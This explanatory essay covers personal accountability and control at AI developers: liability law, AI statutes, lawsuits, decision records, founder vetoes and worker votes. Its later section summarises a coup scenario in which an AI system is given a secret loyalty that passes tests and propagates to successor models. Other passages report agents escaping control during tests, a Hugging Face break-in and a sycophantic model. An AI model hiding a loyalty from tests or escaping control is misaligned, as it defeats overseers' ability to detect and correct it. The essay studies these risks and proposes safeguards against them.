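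The case of TSB, a British bank, most closely resembles an AI launch. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many of them could not access their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, five years after the failure, they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not adequately checking whether the main supplier was ready. Public fines of this kind remain rare. In Britain, a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is also a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but no prosecution is publicly known.

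The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed it, know of no material falsehood in it and are responsible for the controls behind it. Wilfully signing a false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison, but few of the executives who sign are convicted. In the first trial of a chief executive under the law, in 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, although several of his former finance chiefs had admitted taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. A judge in a later civil case held him responsible and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

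American food and drug law is harsher. Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation and didn't can be guilty of a minor crime, even without knowing about the violation. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1975 in the case of John Park, who ran a supermarket chain that had rats in a warehouse. Park had told subordinates to deal with the problem, but they hadn't. He was fined $250, but penalties can be heavier. Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company's eggs gave thousands of people salmonella in 2010, each received three months in prison. Prosecutors use the doctrine only occasionally.

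In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that officers, as well as directors, have a duty to monitor the company. Officers must report serious warning signs, normally within their own area. A chief executive's area is the whole company. The case concerned the head of human resources at McDonald's and complaints of sexual harassment. Shareholders must show that an officer acted in bad faith, as they must with directors, and this suit failed within weeks of the ruling. The ruling matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because both are Delaware companies.

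The last method is to take back pay. Companies listed in the United States must now recover bonuses that executives received because of errors in financial statements, whoever was at fault. The rule applies only to accounting corrections, so a dangerous release would not trigger it. Boards can go further if contracts allow. After staff at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the bank's board cancelled or took back about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay. A regulator later barred him from banking.

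| Model | What the person answers for | How often it is used |
|---|---|---|
| British senior managers | Not taking reasonable steps in their own area | Statements for every senior manager, few public fines |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | A false certificate | Signatures every quarter, few convictions |
| Responsible corporate officer | Failing to prevent a violation they could have prevented | Occasional prosecutions |
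| Delaware officers' duty | Ignoring warnings in bad faith | Few suits, and hard to win |
| Pay recovery | Wrong accounts, or misconduct if the contract covers it | Now compulsory after some accounting corrections, otherwise uncommon |

A rule that punishes managers only for what they knew gives them a reason not to find out. At an AI developer, a manager could cancel a test that might produce an awkward result. The food and drug doctrine removes ignorance as an excuse, but it sometimes leads to convictions of people who did nothing most of us would call wicked. The British test falls between the two and looks best suited to AI, because a manager who skipped an obvious check would fail it.

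### Does personal liability change behaviour?

The best evidence that personal liability makes leaders more cautious comes from nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers who married before and after new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Those who married earlier had more of their household's wealth at stake, for reasons unrelated to how they ran a bank. Banks whose managers had the extra protection borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The unprotected bankers risked a large part of what their families owned, however, and a fine of £81,620 is unlikely to worry a billionaire in the same way.

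Evidence on CEO certification of accounts is mixed. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors barely reacted when the largest American companies first had to certify their accounts in August 2002. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found small gains for banks.

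Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* that, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies relied less on accounting tricks to raise their reported profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending just before the end of a quarter. Such decisions are harder to detect and can do more damage. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found a similar switch at companies that had adopted rules for taking back pay.

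If the chief executive had to sign for every public release, a developer's managers might keep its riskiest models for internal use, which would require no signature. A duty to certify would therefore have to cover internal use and training as well.

Personal liability also has drawbacks. *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) found that American companies cut investment and research and held more cash after the law passed, compared with British and Canadian companies. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) found that directors' pay and insurance premiums rose sharply, and that new directors were less likely to be serving executives. The second study's results fit the worry that liability deters good candidates, but the law also changed the kind of director companies wanted. Because the law did many other things too, neither study isolates the effect of requiring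 a signature.

Managers make defensive decisions, choosing something worse for the organisation because it protects them. In a survey of 950 managers in public administration, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019) found that about 80% admitted to at least one among their ten most important decisions of the past year. Whether this is bad depends on the decision. A chief executive who delays a model by a month out of fear for their own career may help people outside the company, but one who orders 40 pages of legal opinion instead of another week of testing does not.

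### Who pays under the AI laws

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It penalizes the company, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to describe its "internal governance practices" but not to name who approves a release, and no executive has to sign anything. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to the developer, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

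New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that made it much closer to California's law. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the versions. The original would have required developers to designate senior compliance staff. The amended law does not, and it lowers the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to file the names of certain owners and points of contact, but being named as a contact does not make someone accountable for a decision.

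New York could still add personal responsibility without a new law. The office in charge of the RAISE Act will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and the law firm Cooley notes that the office will have broad powers to write rules, including new reporting requirements. The department already requires the top executive and the security chief at banks and insurers to sign a yearly statement about their company's cybersecurity. Requiring a similar statement from AI developers about their safety frameworks would be a small extension of that practice.

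The European Union's AI Act also fines companies. Its voluntary code of practice goes a little further than the American laws, since developers that sign it agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking serious risks to particular people or bodies inside the company. They don't have to publish names, and the code does not fine those people. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

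| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Fines on developers of general models since August 2026 |
| Who pays | The developer, up to $1 million per violation | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million | The developer, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must it name a responsible officer? | No | No | Not publicly, but signatories of the code allocate responsibility internally |
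| Must a leader sign for safety? | No | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Special rules for safety staff | General state law | General EU rules |

### Protection for people who report a danger

Leaders can be held accountable for how they handle a safety warning only if staff can give it without retaliation. California bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports. Officers and directors see the reports each quarter, except any in which they are accused of wrongdoing.

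If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule is strong but covers few people. A "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and contractors lost their protection during the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly analysis. A network engineer who noticed odd traffic, as some at OpenAI did in May 2026, might not qualify. General state law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but perhaps not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

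New York dropped the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act, but the state's general law already protects workers, including many contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's rules also cover contractors, former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press, but they probably offer little protection to a researcher who works in San Francisco.

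### Testimony and lawsuits in 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives on 26 October 2026. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that individuals at other AI companies had received them too, though the agency did not name them. All are witnesses in an investigation, and nobody has charged them with anything. Having to explain themselves is one part of accountability, but they may never face consequences.

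The FTC can go further. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, it imposed a 2023 order on both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. For ten years, Rellas must set up a security programme at any sizeable company he runs that collects people's data. A similar order could suit the head of an AI developer, since it places little burden on an honest person and would still apply to a careless one who changed jobs.

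California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", a standard placeholder for parties the state may identify later. No individual is named as a defendant, and the state attributes the attack to "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development".

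According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major developer had found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

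The attorney general relied on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, and asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

If it counted every Californian reached by misleading statements, the total could run into billions. Either way, the organisations would pay. A separate suit that month, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses and also names no individuals.

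The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, also names Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI and seeks to hold him personally liable. Florida's attorney general said that both had ignored safety warnings and put children at risk (PBS, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). OpenAI did not immediately respond (Vásquez, *OpenAI Lawsuit*). Private plaintiffs have named Altman too, including Michael Lines in a product liability and negligence suit (Tech Justice Law Project, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026).

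Seven earlier suits, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), allege that OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too eager to please its users. OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing the filings. None of these complaints is a finding against Altman. To win against him personally, plaintiffs generally have to show that he took part in the wrongful act himself, so who approved the launch and what they had read matter a great deal.

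### What *Who Can Say No?* proposes

In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues set out how a developer could record its safety decisions. They call for each decision to have a named owner, to be challenged beforehand, and to be subject to a tested power to stop it. The record would document these safeguards across five stages: who supplied the evidence, who objected and how, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards.

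An independent supervisor inside the company would read the whole record. The public would see a summary naming the decision's owner and anyone who overrode a warning. Only the supervisor would see the names of people who objected, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a date and a number as well as a name. They care most about how many decisions changed after a challenge. A count of stops is hard to interpret, because frequent stops may mean that supervisors are careful or that engineers are careless. They would accept a developer's admission that it has never stopped anything.

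The supervisor is the more radical part. All participating developers would fund it through a shared pool, and the developer it supervised could not dismiss it. It could halt a short list of actions, such as a training run above a set size or the use of agents outside a sealed test environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this needs a contract and eventually a law. A single developer could start publishing the records without either.

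The case for this design rests on analogy. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from the Roman veto to the flight recorder, and describes them as illustrations rather than proof. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The design is sensible, but nobody has tested it at an AI developer.

### One launch, written down

In the earlier example, a test suggests a week before launch that a model may help novices make a biological weapon, and the evaluators want another month. Suppose the chief executive decides to launch anyway. With invented details, the record might read:

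| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Novices did better with the model than with a search engine in four of nine tests. Source: head of evaluations, Wednesday. |
| Challenge | Head of evaluations asks for a month to repeat the tests. Received Thursday, before the decision. |
| Decision | Chief executive approves Monday's launch with detailed biology answers switched off. Reason: the four tests all involved answers of that kind. |
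| Stop | The engineer on duty can withdraw the model within an hour. Last practised six weeks ago. |
| Afterwards | Repeat tests due in 30 days. Result to be added here. |

The written objection has already changed the decision, because the chief executive had to find a reason for it and thought of a safeguard while doing so. The reason may be poor, but a reviewer can examine it, and the chief executive can't claim later that nobody raised the problem.

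Suppose the repeat tests show that users can get round the safeguard, and someone has already done so. Reviewers should ask whether the chief executive's reason was fair given the evidence available on Friday. If it was, the decision was reasonable but turned out badly. Now suppose nothing goes wrong, but the chief executive left the space for the reason blank. That decision was worse, and the company should treat it as a failure even though the launch succeeded.

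The hardest part of personal accountability is imposing a penalty. OpenAI's board could, at least formally, cut Altman's pay or dismiss him. But Zuckerberg and Musk can replace their directors, so a damning record would do little more than embarrass them unless a regulator or court acted on it. Courts might well do so, because a document naming the person who overrode a warning would help a plaintiff. For the same reason, the company's own lawyers will advise against writing it. A legislature could help by giving some protection to leaders who kept an honest record and answered the objections in it.

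### Scapegoats

A company that must name one accountable person may choose someone expendable. At TSB, the chief information officer was the only manager regulators publicly fined, although the board had also approved the migration. A developer could make its head of safety accountable for every release, leave the actual decision to the chief executive, and dismiss the head of safety when something went wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a complex failure cannot always be traced to one person, and that people with too much to lose choose whatever is easiest to defend.

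The objection is strong against naming subordinates, but much weaker against naming a chief executive who holds the decision right, controls the budget and can postpone the launch with one message. A simple test is whether the named person had the power to block the decision. At OpenAI, Altman passes this test, while the Safety Advisory Group fails because it only gives advice. At Anthropic, the record should name two people, but it should include the Responsible Scaling Officer only as long as that officer has the actual power to refuse.

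Blame can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, because the aviation regulator would rather learn about mistakes than punish them. A developer could similarly avoid penalizing an engineer who admits to misconfiguring a test, while holding the person who chose to launch to a stricter standard.

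A leader could also avoid personal accountability by delegating. If Altman delegated a release decision, the record would name the delegate instead of him. British banking rules address this problem by requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to choose a suitable delegate and supervise them. Under that principle, the record would also name Altman and include his reasons for choosing the delegate.

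## Trusted founders or divided power

Unlike fines and dismissals, which come after a decision, the rules on who holds the votes at an AI developer apply beforehand. People who worry about AI safety disagree about what those rules should be. Some would give control to founders who care about safety and protect them from investors. Others would require several people to agree before anything dangerous goes ahead, however good the founder seems.

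### The case for trusted founders

The argument for trusting founders has four steps:

1. Markets reward developers that release capable models quickly.
2. Outside shareholders would therefore remove a leader who gave up profit for safety.
3. Founders who started a company for the sake of its mission will resist that pressure.
4. So those founders should have enough votes that investors can't remove them.

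Anthropic's share structure, which gives its founders extra votes, follows this reasoning. According to KSL, the company's prospectus describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

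Extra votes shield a founder from only part of the pressure for speed. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. He also counted roughly $800 billion of commitments for computing power against $131 billion in hand. A founder whom nobody can remove still has to meet those commitments and compete with OpenAI.

It is also unclear whether shareholders would punish caution. No frontier developer's investors are publicly known to have forced out a leader for being too careful. At Meta, some outside shareholders wanted more care than the founder did. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting activists who raised such issues at its annual meetings.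 Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them every time. A pension fund that owns shares in hospitals and banks as well as an AI developer also has a selfish reason to want safe models, which a fund that owns only the developer lacks.

Anthropic's investors couldn't have dismissed Amodei on their own, because the trust elects most of the directors. The founders' special share would probably help them if they tried to weaken the trust, so it protects them partly from the people who are supposed to oversee them.

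### What the founders want

Anthropic's founders have a better claim to trust than most. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts. Anthropic later restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. It also told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. Choices like these are better evidence of trustworthiness than speeches, although saving scarce computing power can also be good business.

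The founders also have a lot of money at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's holding at only about 2% of the company, but 2% of Anthropic is a fortune. At the offering price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth:

240 million × $83 = $19.9 billion

Even a very generous founder has a reason to care about the share price. After giving away the promised 80%, each founder would keep about $4 billion. If a long delay cut the share price by 10%, a founder would lose $400 million of that, and the causes they support would lose $1.6 billion.

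Ambition may matter more than money. In *Anthropic* (2026), The Week's round-up of press comment, Jasmine Sun of the *New York Times* says Amodei believes that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that our survival depends on Anthropic building it before less responsible competitors do. Someone who sincerely believes both will see falling behind as dangerous, and giving money to charity won't change that. In the same round-up, a former employee says many staff think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power.

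Outsiders can't easily tell such a belief from a plain wish to win. Altman has made similar promises without having founder control. Sataua (2026), in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*, reported that Altman said he would slow down for humanity's sake even if the decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now", and that this would not be a hard choice. He may well mean it, but a leader who would give in under pressure could say the same thing, and so could one who has misjudged himself.

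Values can also drift, even when a company has locked in its founders' votes. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He was reporting opinions, which may be wrong. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and wanted developers to compete on safety.

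In the early copy of the filing that Reuters saw, the founders' control begins to end only when two or fewer founders "or their successors" remain, according to Ya Libnan. If the final version also counts successors, which is uncertain, the special share could outlast every founder, and the public would be relying on the character of people it can't identify.

### The case for divided power

The opposing argument does not require anyone to identify a good founder:

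1. Leaders vary a lot, and outsiders can't reliably tell which ones will judge badly.
2. One terrible decision can do more harm than many good ones can make up for.
3. If several people must all approve a launch, a reckless one needs all of them to be wrong at once.
4. So no single person should be able to approve a dangerous launch.

The studies of sudden deaths support the claim that leaders vary, at least in how much they benefit shareholders. The claim about terrible decisions is true only of irreversible harm. A model that gives bad tax advice can be fixed the following week, so requiring several approvals makes sense for the few dangerous launches but would be a nuisance for the rest.

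The benefit of several approvals is easy to calculate. Suppose that a launch is dangerous and that anyone reviewing it wrongly approves it 10% of the time. If three people must all approve and their mistakes are independent, the chance that it goes ahead is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If one person wrongly approves 10% of dangerous launches, 100 out of 1,000 would get through. If three such people judged independently and all had to approve, one would get through. People may check less carefully when they know that others are checking too, but each of the three would have to wrongly approve about 46% of dangerous launches before the group did as badly as one careful person.

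Independence is much harder to get. The three may have read the same mistaken test report, or all own shares in the company. Suppose that half the time they simply share one judgement, right or wrong, and otherwise judge separately:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

Requiring three approvals now only halves the risk. Anthropic requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a launch, but in 2024 that officer's job passed from one co-founder to another. People who left one company together to start another will probably make many of the same mistakes.

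Requiring all three people to approve a launch also blocks more safe launches. If each person independently and wrongly rejects 10% of safe launches, the chance that at least one of them rejects a given safe launch is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

| Who must approve | Dangerous launches that go ahead | Safe launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Three people, independent mistakes | 0.1% | 27.1% |
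| Three people who share a judgement a fifth of the time | 2.1% | 23.7% |
| Three people who share a judgement half the time | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| Three people who always share a judgement | 10% | 10% |

Whether three people should review launches instead of one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 50 of every 1,000 proposed launches are dangerous, three independent people stop about five more of them than one person would, but also block about 162 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous launch does more than about 33 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. Help with a biological weapon would easily exceed that threshold, but most product faults wouldn't. In this simple model, shared mistakes reduce the extra dangerous launches stopped and the extra safe ones blocked by the same proportion, so the threshold doesn't change.

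### When the dangerous mistake is doing nothing

Suppose a released model is breaking into hospitals' computers and needs to be switched off. If three people must all agree to the shutdown, and each independently fails to see the need 10% of the time, the model stays on 27.1% of the time. If one person decides alone, it stays on 10% of the time. If any one of the three can order the shutdown, it stays on only when all of them miss the problem, which happens 0.1% of the time. Launching a model should therefore require all three to agree, but any one of them should be able to shut it down.

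This rule doesn't cover every case. A model that can find flaws in hospital software might be dangerous to release, because criminals could use it, and dangerous to withhold, because criminals may find the flaws first with another tool. Neither releasing nor withholding it is then the safe default, and extra vetoes could make things worse.

Dividing power inside one developer also doesn't reduce the risk from the others. If six developers each faced one dangerous launch, and each had a single decider with a 10% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If five of them adopted three independent vetoes and the sixth didn't, the chance would fall to about 10%, nearly all of it from the sixth. Founders have less reason to accept vetoes voluntarily when they have more control.

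People who hold a veto may also lose it. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about guardians of a company's mission who can override its investors. Only three for-profit businesses had ever had them: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, whose separate board fought for years with its owner, Unilever. Supporters of trusted founders can fairly point out that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did badly, though three cases can't show that the idea always fails.

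### Do developers under one person's control have worse safety records?

Critics of founder control sometimes claim that they do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. These were the grades in December 2025:

| Developer | Grade | Could one person decide shareholder votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | No |
| OpenAI | C+ | No |
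| Google DeepMind | C | No |
| xAI | D | Yes, Musk |
| Meta | D | Yes, Zuckerberg |
| DeepSeek | D | Yes, Liang |

The three developers under one person's control ranked lowest of the six. If control had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this result would be 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six. But the institute also graded Alibaba, a Chinese company that no individual controls, and gave it a D-minus, the lowest grade of all.

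Grades of this kind depend heavily on what companies publish, and actual incidents show a less clear pattern. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and the company apologised. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later was far more serious, and it involved OpenAI, where no founder controls the votes.

Even a perfect correlation between founder control and weak safety would not show that founder control is the cause. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic talked about the dangers of AI from the start, and that concern could explain both their early safety research and their willingness to accept unusual limits on their own power. A founder who hates being contradicted may both keep voting control and ignore safety advice, and taking away that control would not change the founder's temperament. DeepSeek differs from the others in its country, laws and size as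 well as its ownership. With so few developers and so many differences among them, no statistical method could separate these explanations.

Anthropic's good grade isn't evidence for founder control either, because its leaders had no extra votes until the 2026 listing. If its safety work gets noticeably better or worse from now on, the new votes might be the reason, but so might its new shareholders or its more powerful models.

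### If staff can no longer refuse

Besides directors and officers, a developer's staff have an informal veto, because the leader needs them to do the work. OpenAI's employees used that power in 2023 to bring a leader back, and they could also use it to refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argued that AI could take this power away.

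Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. AI that outperformed human experts could replace those people. If its developers had trained it to obey one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's consent.

In one of their scenarios, a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical orders as well, but managers argue that this would harm productivity. Once the engineers are gone, the chief executive could, without needing their agreement, tell the system to give the next model a secret loyalty. That model would behave normally in tests while serving the chief executive's interests. It then helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, until a descendant is running military equipment.

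A leader could also reserve the best model for personal use, perhaps claiming that security required it. Davidson and his co-authors estimated how large a workforce that might provide. They took a forecast that the largest developer's chips could perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030, and estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the developer could run:

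10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies, at the low end

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies, at the high end

Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all this would require AI far more capable than any that existed then, and they made no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. Giving a model a sophisticated secret loyalty also took so much technical work that coworkers would probably have noticed. Automating AI research would remove those coworkers, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that such automation is now the core of Anthropic's business plan.

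They proposed several safeguards. Developers would set rules against AI helping with a coup, and independent teams would test whether models followed them. Auditors would examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Security would have to hold even against senior executives, and several independent outsiders would have access to the same capabilities as the leader. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

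The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that some, such as government oversight, are outside the leader's control, and that people may never consider seizing power if no clear opportunity arises. This is reasonable, but the safeguards also create risks. Giving more outsiders access to a very capable model creates more chances for theft and misuse. A government could also use the fear of a coup to justify putting its own allies in charge of supervising developers, which would shift the danger from the developers to the government without reducing it.

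Replacing staff with AI doesn't necessarily weaken the check on a leader. A leader can't use the threat of dismissal or lost income to pressure a model trained to refuse illegal or dangerous orders. But the leader's company trains the model, so someone outside the company has to be able to inspect the training. Directors' vetoes would have the same weakness if the directors all relied on the company's AI to explain the test results. Their mistakes would then be almost perfectly correlated, as in the last row of the veto table.

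Altman has a related worry that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI while everyone else loses their say. He said so in an August interview reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026), adding that fear of AI escaping human control could bring this about, because frightened people might trade away too much liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a dig at Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block dangerous models.

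Altman has an interest in lighter regulation, and he runs one of the handful of companies he was describing. He still has a point, since strict rules can favour the few developers that can afford to follow them. But letting more people use AI would not give them a say in which models OpenAI trains or releases.

### Giving workers or the public a vote

Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposed giving workers their own chamber alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Ferreras argued that people inside the industry learn about AI much sooner than regulators, and that companies can offset whistleblower protections with generous severance packages and non-disclosure agreements.

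Her proposal goes further than the German system, in which workers at the largest companies elect half of the supervisory board but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who breaks ties. A milder form of worker representation seems to do companies little economic harm. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a 1994 German reform that ended compulsory worker seats at some newly founded companies. They found that worker seats had little effect on wages and, if anything, were associated with more investment.

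AI workers may not vote for caution, though, because they can have a lot of money at stake. Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees became millionaires when the company went public, according to The Week. OpenAI's staff stood to lose a large share sale when they demanded Altman's return. A workers' chamber might be more cautious if its members were chosen from safety staff or gave up their shares while they served. The chamber would lose much of its purpose if AI replaced most of the workers.

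Strong formal representation can still fail, as it did at Volkswagen. Worker representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes, enough to block major decisions. The company still cheated on emissions tests for about 11 million cars, and American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. Directors have little use for a vote if they don't know what the engineers are doing, and both the workers and the state had jobs to protect.

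The public has even less say at AI developers. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. They would be worth about $70 billion at the offering price. But they are Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes, so the fund can pay for good causes but has no say over a launch.

Facebook tried letting users vote on changes to its policies, with poor results. Under the system, introduced in 2009, a vote was binding only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on whether to abolish the system, and most opposed abolishing it. Turnout was less than 0.1% of Facebook's billion or so users, so the vote wasn't binding, and the company abolished the system.

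A small panel of citizens chosen by lot, like a jury, would avoid low turnout and would be harder for a government to fill with allies. Its members could hear from the evaluators and the chief executive before a dangerous launch and have the power to delay it. They would need independent experts to help them question the evidence, and the developer would have to trust them with secrets that a foreign intelligence service would pay for.
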